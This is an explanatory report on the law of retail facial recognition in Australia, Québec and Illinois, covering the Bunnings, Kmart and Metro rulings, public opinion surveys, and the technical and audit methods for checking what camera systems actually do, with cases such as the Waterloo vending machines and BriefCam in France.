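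- *Serious threat.* It is unreasonable or impracticable to get consent, and the organisation reasonably believes that the collection is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, or to public health or safety.
- *Unlawful activity.* The organisation has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct related to its own functions, and reasonably believes that the collection is necessary for it to take appropriate action.

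Only the exception for threats requires an organisation to show that obtaining consent would have been impractical, so a shop that relies on the exception for unlawful activity does not have to show this.

#### Why Bunnings could act without consent

The Administrative Review Tribunal found in February 2026 that both exceptions covered Bunnings, the hardware chain. Much of the decision depended on the word "necessary", which the Privacy Commissioner argued meant essential. According to Pinsent Masons, the tribunal preferred a weaker meaning, under which a measure must be more than helpful, desirable or convenient but need not be indispensable.

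Bunnings needed only reasonable grounds for believing that facial recognition was necessary. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* lists three factors the tribunal used to judge those grounds: whether the system suited the problem, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether the benefits were proportionate to the loss of privacy.

A store manager in Melbourne estimated that his team faced threats or abuse every two to three days, and Bunnings calculated that the worst 10% of offenders caused at least 66% of its theft losses (AAP's *Crime entitled Bunnings to snag shoppers' facial data*). Those figures support using a tool that recognises repeat offenders, and security experts had found no other measure that would identify them consistently. The tribunal reasoned that the system worked because it could examine "nearly every person who entered a Bunnings store", a feature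 that asking for consent would have removed.

The evidence that it worked is less solid. Mondaq lists a theft reduction of about 13% among the facts that supported the tribunal's decision. That number is hard to interpret without knowing which stores and periods Bunnings compared. *Lowest prices were just the beginning* (Panichi, 2026), a journalist's account of the hearing for the magazine Inside Story, reports that a Bunnings witness conceded the trial had produced no visible decline in incidents. Both statements could be true if the value of stolen goods fell while the number of incidents did not.

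The regulator's barrister also suggested to a witness that in one two-month period the system had produced sixteen false alerts and no correct ones. The company's head of security operations accepted that there had been false alerts but said staff had used discretion in reviewing them. One bad period is weak evidence about a three-year trial, but it shows how much the decision depended on the standard of reasonable belief, since a tribunal that required proof of effectiveness might have decided differently.

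#### Fear of a general licence

Margarita Vladimirova, who teaches law at Monash University, fears that other companies will use the ruling to avoid asking for consent. In *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, she argues that organisations will need only "a risk-management narrative based on personal statements", and that the same logic could extend to workplaces and schools. The legal requirement for consent would then have little practical effect.

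The tribunal tested Bunnings' belief against records of violence and theft, the layout of its stores and the design of the system, and it stressed that the company faced unusual risks. But much of the evidence came from Bunnings' own employees, and many businesses could collect similar statements.

Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* suggests that open-air markets might also qualify, because they cover large areas, let vehicles in and have stallholders who use potential weapons in their daily work. The law firm presents this as an opportunity for its clients, which supports Vladimirova's prediction about how businesses will read the decision.

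Coles and Woolworths, Australia's two largest grocers, were also running trials of facial recognition by September 2026, according to Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026). Bunnings will expand to Victoria from mid-2027, after its South Australian launch. The OAIC told Information Age that it had played no role in "endorsing or approving" the plan.

Bunnings promises to use the system only against serious harm, which it defines to include high-value theft as well as violence and harassment. The tribunal accepted a similar combination. A grocer that mainly loses meat and cosmetics to shoplifters would have a weaker case, because under the OAIC's updated guide, scanning everyone is not proportionate when the misconduct is neither violent nor part of a repeated pattern.

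### Kmart and refund fraud

Kmart, which has the same owner as Bunnings, also tried to use the unlawful activity exception, but for refund fraud. It ran facial recognition in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022 to catch people claiming refunds for goods they had not bought.

The cameras captured five or six images of each customer at the entrance, and the system made a template from the best one. If the customer later went to the returns counter, the system scanned her again and searched for her among everyone who had entered that store. Staff suspicious of a refund could then watch the footage of her arrival, presumably to see whether she had carried the goods in. The system also compared her with a list of suspected fraudsters that the stores shared.

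The search at the counter would have failed if Kmart had deleted unmatched faces at once, as Bunnings did. It had to keep the images and templates of all its customers for a time, in case one of them asked for a refund. (The published decision blacks out how long.)

Kind ruled against Kmart in August 2025. She accepted that the chain had reason to suspect fraud and that the manager behind the project genuinely believed the system was necessary. But she found that belief unreasonable, based on the same three factors.

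The system was only partly suitable, because the cameras could not deal with all five refund tricks Kmart knew of. Kmart could also have put the returns counter at or before the entrance, so that nobody could pick up goods inside and pretend to return them, attached electronic tags to its stock, or demanded proof of purchase. Kmart argued that an alternative should count only if it was equally effective. Kind disagreed, because shops normally combine several security measures and no single one has to be sufficient by itself.

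Kmart started requiring proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns in August 2024. One of its managers told Kind that customers had become significantly more aggressive as a result. This is a drawback of the less intrusive option for the staff at the counter. Kind replied that any way of refusing a refund can lead to difficult encounters.

To assess proportionality, she weighed the small amount of fraud the system had prevented against the scanning of tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. She also compared the prevented fraud with Kmart's revenue of $9.2 billion, but that comparison is weak because almost any kind of fraud looks small beside a national chain's revenue. Her comparison with Kmart's own estimate of its refund fraud is more useful because it shows how little of the problem the system solved.

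The Administrative Review Tribunal is now reviewing the decision and has scheduled hearings for early 2027, according to the OAIC. Kmart may benefit from the tribunal's relaxed approach to reasonable belief in the Bunnings case. However, Kmart kept the data of people who matched nobody, and its main aim was to stop fraud, though it says some suspects were violent.

### Two rulings on Metro

Metro, a Canadian grocery company, planned a trial in up to ten Québec grocery stores and pharmacies. It would have stored templates of suspected repeat offenders and alerted staff when one of these people came in. The province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), made two decisions about the plan that at first seem contradictory.

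On 18 February 2025 the CAI held that matching shoppers against the database was a form of identity verification. Québec law requires express consent for that, so the CAI prohibited the database. On 1 April 2026 it found, on the separate question of necessity, that the collection was necessary.

National Law Review's *The CAI's Facial Recognition Ruling* (2026) describes the second decision as a reluctant approval. Metro had documented the losses and incidents behind the plan, including an estimated C$30 million of theft by outsiders in 2024, and had already tried less intrusive measures. It promised not to keep the templates of people who matched nobody and to limit storage to eighteen months. But the CAI found the evidence of the system's accuracy weak. One supplier admitted that he had "no idea" how the system created face templates, because he only resold it. The CAI also warned that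 basing a watchlist on police reports instead of convictions means presuming people guilty. Metro must report to the CAI every six months for two years, and the CAI can change its conclusion if the system performs badly.

The necessity ruling does not lift the ban. Metro has appealed against the consent ruling to the Court of Québec, and unless it wins, it cannot use the database without express consent. In Australia, a company that meets the conditions of an exception does not need consent, but in Québec, as the CAI reads the law, Metro has to both show necessity and get consent. No shop can get express consent from everyone who walks in, so if the court upholds the 2025 ruling, supermarket watchlists of this kind will be practically impossible in the province.

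### Written releases in Illinois

The US state of Illinois has had a strict consent rule since 2008. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company, before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, to tell them in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and to get a written release. The act exempts some organisations, such as many banks, but it has no exception for catching shoplifters.

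Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, people can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law negligently and $5,000 if it does so intentionally or recklessly. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a mother to sue the theme park company Six Flags, which had taken her teenage son's thumbprint for a season pass, without showing that he had suffered any further harm. Since 2024 the law has limited each person to one payment, however many times a company scanned them. Even so, a shop that negligently scanned 10,000 customers without their consent could owe $10 million.

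Some companies have withheld products or features from Illinois instead of collecting releases. Google does not offer familiar-face alerts on its Nest home cameras there, and Sony did not sell its face-recognising robot dog, Aibo, in the state. The owner of a Nest camera could sign a release, but her visitors and the postman would not have signed one. A shop would face the same problem with everyone who came in.

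This is good evidence that the law changes what companies sell, but it concerns home devices. The effect on shops is harder to see, because a retailer that decides against face scanning has no reason to announce it. Even with the law in place, a customer sued Home Depot in 2025, alleging that cameras at its self-checkout tills in Illinois had scanned his face without a release.

### What people say they want

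Surveys of public opinion seem to conflict. The OAIC's survey of Australians found a sharp rise in the share who consider facial recognition one of their biggest privacy risks, but a poll for the Australian Retail Council, a retail lobby group, found strong support for using it against violent offenders (Kelly, 2026, *Retailers welcome WA's facial recognition tech trail*). DefSec's *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition in New Zealand stores following Australian win* contrasts New Zealand retailers' favourable published results with those of the country's privacy regulator and of academic studies in the United States.

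| Who asked | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OAIC | Facial recognition is one of the biggest privacy risks | 27% in 2023, 45% in 2026 |
| Australian Retail Council | Identifying people who have threatened shop staff with a weapon | 81% support |
| Australian Retail Council | Identifying people who have assaulted staff or customers | 80% support |
| New Zealand's privacy regulator | Use of facial recognition in shops | 41% concerned or very concerned |
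| US academic studies | Use in shops against crime | 54% to 59% find it acceptable |

The sponsors probably influenced the results, since a retailer can choose to ask about armed robbers and a privacy regulator can choose to ask about risks. But the answers are compatible even if every survey was fair. If 45% of Australians name facial recognition as a major risk and 81% support its use against people who have threatened staff with weapons, then at least

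45 + 81 − 100 = 26

per cent must hold both views, assuming that the two surveys represent the same population. There is nothing odd about this. A person can consider a technology dangerous and still want shops to use it in the worst cases, as many people do with police firearms.

The retail poll also asked about identifying offenders. A shop has to scan everyone to find them, and support might be lower if the question mentioned that. Majority support can help a legislature decide whether to create an exception, but it is not consent, because the 81% cannot agree on behalf of the other 19%.

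People answering opinion surveys have to imagine a camera, often while they are at home. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *"Did you know this camera tracks your mood?"*, used experience sampling, questioning people repeatedly during their ordinary lives. For ten days, 123 participants received realistic descriptions of camera analysis that might be happening in the places they visited, and reported whether they expected it and how comfortable they were with it.

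Many participants expected security cameras in public places, but other uses surprised them, and some made them particularly uncomfortable. Their answers depended on the purpose, the type of venue and who would receive the data. Participants knew the scenarios were hypothetical and might have reacted differently to a real scan. Still, the variation in their answers explains why a single yes or no to "facial recognition" reveals so little about what people would accept.

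If operators had to ask permission every time, a commuter who passes dozens of cameras a day would soon agree to everything without reading it. Zhang and colleagues discuss software assistants that could learn a person's preferences and make most of these decisions for her. To act on a decision, though, a camera would still have to work out which face in view was hers.

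## Checking that a camera system does what its operator says

A shopper who accepts a face scan because a sign says it will be deleted within ten seconds can't check whether it is. Often the shop can't either. It may have bought the camera from an installer, who got it from a manufacturer, who got the software from another company, and each firm passes on the description it received.

### The vending machines at Waterloo

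In October 2023 the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada, hired the company Adaria to run 29 snack vending machines on its main campus. Adaria installed them in December. In February 2024 one broke down and displayed an error message containing the program name "Invenda.Vending.FacialRecognition.App.exe". Students complained to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, whose investigator, John Gayle, described what had happened in *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025).

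Adaria had bought or leased the machines from the confectionery company Mars, which had ordered them from Invenda, a maker of connected vending machines. Invenda had installed face software from another company. The university had a contract only with Adaria, which had said in its bid that it would use no subcontractors and apparently did not know of the face software.

An optical sensor in each machine filmed continuously. The software searched every frame for faces, estimated each person's age and gender, and counted people by comparing one frame with the next. When somebody bought a snack, the machine sent the time, the estimates and the number of people to Invenda's cloud service.

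The companies denied that this involved personal information. Invenda formally warranted that the software ran entirely on the machine and neither stored nor transmitted images. Mars wrote that the machines could not capture images. The university argued that the sensor was too coarse to count as a camera.

Gayle rejected that argument. The sensors produced pictures at least 640 pixels wide, and according to forensic research he cited, a face must be at least about 20 pixels wide for a stranger to be identified, which is 3% of that width. The software's manual included a sample input image of photographic quality.

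Mars was therefore wrong about whether the machines captured faces. Gayle found no evidence that anyone had kept the faces, so Invenda may have been right that they were not stored. That finding offers little reassurance, because he worked from documents, his report describes no test of a machine, and Invenda had already given assurances that all the data was gone.

Under the ruling, holding a face in memory for milliseconds was still collection. An Ontario university may collect personal information only if a statute authorises the collection, the information is used for law enforcement, or a lawful activity requires it. Customers' ages may be useful to a snack company, but a machine doesn't need them to sell chocolate. The university also hadn't told anyone about the cameras.

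Gayle thought the contract was reasonable but the purchasing process was deficient. The university had skipped its own risk assessment because it expected the machines to handle only payment details. He thought the bid should have made the university suspicious, since it described new "intelligent" machines that needed heavy traffic or people lingering nearby. This was a fairly weak warning, because any snack vendor wants a busy location.

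The regulator's first report, published on 11 June 2025 according to Imprint's *Information watchdog addresses UW responsibility in vending machine privacy violations* (2025), named the wrong maker of the software that had analysed students' faces. The university had supplied the name and, sixteen months after the error message, had still not identified the right company. The company named in the report protested that its product was not in the machines. In the revised report of 27 August, Gayle treated the mistake as further evidence that the university had not understood what it was buying.

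The university disabled the software in February 2024 and removed the machines by March. The case ended with two recommendations, on privacy policies and purchasing, which the university accepted. Since 1 July 2025, Ontario law has required a privacy impact assessment in similar circumstances.

In privacylawyer.ca's *Ontario privacy finding* (2025), a Canadian privacy lawyer objects that the decision blames the university for missing something hidden, and asks whether hospitals must now take apart every device they buy. He suggests asking suppliers about biometric features and adding warranties that allow the buyer to cancel. Asking whether a machine contains a camera takes little effort, but Adaria might have sincerely answered no, so a buyer also needs some way to test the answer.

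### What each check can prove

#### Assessments and contracts

A buyer who does a privacy impact assessment before purchase has to list what the system captures, where the data goes and who can see it. The OAIC strongly recommends publishing the assessment, and warns that one assessment may not suit every branch of a chain. An assessment can find gaps in a plan, but its accuracy depends on the supplier's answers. Cadillac Fairview even had an engineering professor's opinion that its mall data was anonymous.

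A contract can penalize a supplier for giving false answers. The OAIC advises operators to include review and audit clauses and to keep using them, because checking a supplier should not be a "set and forget" exercise. Waterloo's contract let the university hire an outside information security auditor, but Gayle's report mentions no such audit. A useful clause would also cover the supplier's own suppliers, since Adaria could not have shown an auditor software it didn't know about.

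#### Recording network traffic

To test whether images leave a camera, an engineer can place a recorder between the camera and the rest of the network and log the time, size and destination of every message. Cameras normally encrypt their messages, but the engineer can still see how much data they send. Video at one megabit a second adds up to about 10.8 gigabytes a day, while 1,000 text alerts of 200 bytes each add up to 0.2 megabytes, so a camera that sends only 0.2 megabytes a day is not streaming video.

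A camera system that sends only 0.2 megabytes of data could still be sending face templates. A template of 512 numbers takes up 512 bytes if the software rounds each number to a single byte, so about 390 templates would fit. To rule this out, the tester has to read the messages, which usually requires the supplier's help.

A recording of a camera's network traffic covers only the days when someone is recording. The camera might store pictures and send them later, after an alert or when a support engineer logs in, or it might send them over a mobile connection that bypasses the recorder.

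In November 2022 the security researcher Paul Moore published evidence that eufy home cameras sent face images to the company's cloud servers even when the owner had turned cloud storage off, according to Mozilla Foundation's *eufy Indoor Cam S350 Privacy Review*. HotHardware's *Anker Apologizes For Eufy Cameras Uploading Unencrypted Content Without User Consent* reports that he found the addresses of unencrypted images in the source code of eufy's web portal. The images stayed online even after a user deleted the original footage. Moore could check this because he owned the device and had an account, unlike a shopper walking past a shop's camera.

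#### Signed software and remote attestation

A supplier signs software by attaching a code that only it can produce, and a protected camera runs only software with that code. This stops intruders from installing their own programs, but it doesn't show what the supplier's program does.

Remote attestation lets someone check which software a device has installed. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The checker sends the device a fresh challenge, such as a random number. A protected part of the chip computes a fingerprint of the installed software and signs it together with the challenge, so nobody can reuse an old reply. The checker then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

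Someone still has to check what the approved version does. If the supplier publishes its source code, an expert can read it, compile it and confirm that the result matches the running program, as *Sharing without Showing* (2024) describes for cloud services. A supplier that keeps its code secret would have to show it to an independent laboratory. The evidence that a system is running the approved version also depends on the chip maker's attestation service and an up-to-date list of approved versions, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out.

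A perfect match shows what software is installed on the device, but not what the device computes afterwards. Kiri and colleagues use a stronger technique called proof of execution. The protected part of the chip monitors one run of the program, aborts it if anything interferes, and signs the result. A checker can then confirm that a result such as "one person" came from the approved program working on a real camera image, without seeing the image. On a small development board, proof of execution added 0.83 milliseconds to a run of just over a second.

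For privacy, however, the important claim is usually that something did not happen. A proof that the approved program counted one person does not rule out another program saving a picture a moment later. Kiri and colleagues also exclude attacks that involve tampering with the hardware.

Visitors could in principle do some of this checking themselves. In *DB-PAISA* (2024), Bagayatkar, Kim and Tsudik built a phone app that requests information from nearby devices. Each participating device replies with its capabilities and a signed report on its software, even if malware controls the rest of the device. The system cannot find hidden devices that do not take part, and it relies on the manufacturer's description being accurate. One of the Waterloo machines would presumably have replied with Invenda's description and an accurate report that its software was unaltered. Bagayatkar and colleagues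 write that manufacturers largely ignore such security techniques because they have no compelling reason to adopt them.

#### Hardware that cannot output images

A sensor is easier to check if its connection has too little bandwidth to send images, because an engineer can measure the bandwidth once and no software update can increase it. A metadata-only setting alone does not offer this advantage.

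The sensor's connection has to be very slow to limit leaks of images. An uncompressed 20-by-20-pixel grayscale image of a face takes 400 bytes, so a reprogrammed sensor could leak one in four seconds at 100 bytes a second. At one byte a minute, it would need almost seven hours.

#### Published test results

Published tests mostly measure accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long run tests of face recognition software, and *AI auditing* (2024) includes them in its review of audits outside universities. These tests measure how often an algorithm confuses the faces in the test photographs. They do not cover a particular shop's cameras, threshold or watchlist, or what the shop does with the images.

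#### Regulators' inspections

Unlike visitors and most researchers, a regulator can demand access to the equipment and the supplier's servers. Investigators found the templates from Cadillac Fairview's malls and the central database at Linate airport this way. But an inspection shows the system only as it is on the day of the visit, and inspectors often have to reconstruct earlier use from logs that the operator or supplier designed.

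### An update that added facial recognition

In August 2016 Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of municipalities in Normandy, bought BriefCam, software for searching long video recordings. It could not recognise faces at the time. The supplier added facial recognition in a 2018 update and switched it on by default, according to CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique*, an outside audit from December 2023. The municipalities had to install updates to keep the software working.

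The French police had the same software. In an official inspection report, *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police*, Duthe, Girault and colleagues (2024) write that the supplier introduced facial recognition in November 2018 without particularly informing users. The auditor dates the change to April of that year. A careful assessment in 2016 would have correctly recorded that the software did not recognise faces, but it would have been out of date two years later without anyone at the venue deciding to add facial recognition.

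#### The audit in Normandy

On 22 November 2023 a court in Caen ordered the municipalities to delete the data they had collected with BriefCam. The municipalities hired CNPP, a French consultancy, to find out whether they had used facial recognition. Its auditor examined the servers for two days, and a court officer recorded the main evidence.

The facial recognition function was off. The software's log showed one use in the previous 365 days, when someone using the IT department's account created a face watchlist on 28 February 2023 and deleted it eight seconds later. The folder for face images was empty. CNPP concluded that the municipalities had not actively used facial recognition during that period.

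That seems a fair reading, but the evidence had gaps. The software deletes log entries after 365 days, so the auditor could not check the years before December 2022. Two accounts could alter the database containing the log, and their passwords were stored in another log on the server. The auditor also couldn't watch the software analyse a video, because it had stopped working properly, probably when somebody shut the servers down abruptly.

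#### The police inspection

Duthe and colleagues made no technical check, explaining that the log did not record which functions people had used. They relied instead on what police staff told them. Staff reported using facial recognition once, during the riots of summer 2023, among at least 563 uses of the software. The inspectors called that use illegal.

The log in Normandy recorded the creation of a face watchlist. If the police versions worked the same way, the inspectors could have used their logs to check the staff's statements for the preceding year.

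France's data protection authority, CNIL, was also slow to reach the evidence. Its *Décision n° MED-2024-150* (2024) records that it sent the interior ministry a questionnaire on 6 December 2023, received the answers on 18 March 2024 and then inspected on site. Because the log kept only 365 days of entries, each month of waiting removed a month of older ones. Thiérache's *French governmental bodies are under scrutiny by the Data Protection Authority* (2025) reports that CNIL eventually issued a formal notice telling the ministry to comply with data protection law. Canon, which owns BriefCam, withdrew facial recognition from the versions it sells in France from January 2024.

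Venues need software updates to repair security holes, but they can require the supplier to announce new functions and deliver them switched off. They can also keep a fingerprint of the version they tested, and repeat the assessment and the traffic recording whenever the installed version no longer matches it.

### Matching claims to tests

Each test below works best with volunteers who walk past the camera at known times, because the tester then knows which faces to look for.

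| Claim | Test that would support it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Images never leave the device | Record and decrypt all its traffic for several weeks, including during alerts and remote maintenance, and check for other radio connections | A change after the test |
| Nothing is stored | Copy the memory, disks, backups and supplier's database after the volunteers pass, and search for their faces and templates | Copies in places that nobody disclosed |
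| We delete unmatched faces within a minute | Make the same search just after the minute ends, and again the next day | Ordinary security video, if the tester leaves it out |
| The data are anonymous | List every stored field, then have an expert try to link the records to photographs of the volunteers and to their earlier visits | A better attack, or data from elsewhere |
| We do not use facial recognition | Check whether the software makes face templates, which services are running and what the logs record | Use before the oldest log entry |
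| The cameras run the approved version | Remote attestation | What the approved version does |

### How failures come to light

In 2017 an advertising screen outside a Peppes Pizza restaurant in Oslo crashed and exposed a log of the people in front of it. The log recorded how long they looked and whether they smiled, according to Naked Security (2017). Program code on a mall map exposed Cadillac Fairview's system in 2018, and an error message exposed Waterloo's in 2024. People discovered all three systems because software failed in public view, so a more reliable program could have gone on analysing faces unnoticed.

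Other discoveries began with investigations by outsiders rather than checks by the operator. In November 2023, French journalists at Disclose reported on police use of BriefCam, which led to the official inspections. Moore investigated his own eufy device.

The consequences varied. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on facial recognition, while Waterloo received only recommendations. Three companies that distributed eufy cameras paid New York State $450,000 after an investigation found that outsiders could watch some live video without logging in, according to Hunton's *NY Attorney General Secures $450,000 Settlement Over eufy Home Security Camera*.

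In 2025 the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused to let shoppers proceed with a class action against Cadillac Fairview. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario explains that the court could not treat the regulators' report as proof of what it described, and the shoppers' expert had relied on it entirely. That left only the company's expert, who said that nobody could identify a person from the numbers the system produced. The shoppers would have needed their own technical evidence about a system that the company had switched off in 2018.

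Independent technical audits of cameras in real venues seem rare. The Normandy audit is an unusual public example, and it followed a court order. More often, people close to a system vouch for it, as Fereydouni and colleagues did when they credited their own market study with "strict adherence to privacy".

There may be more audits than the public record suggests. CNPP marked every page of its report confidential, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that companies often correct the problems a thorough audit finds before launch, so the public never hears of those problems. It also describes how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru exposed bias in facial analysis systems by testing them on a varied set of faces. They could run these tests because companies sold access to the software online. A researcher who wants to test a supermarket's cameras in the same way needs the supermarket's permission.
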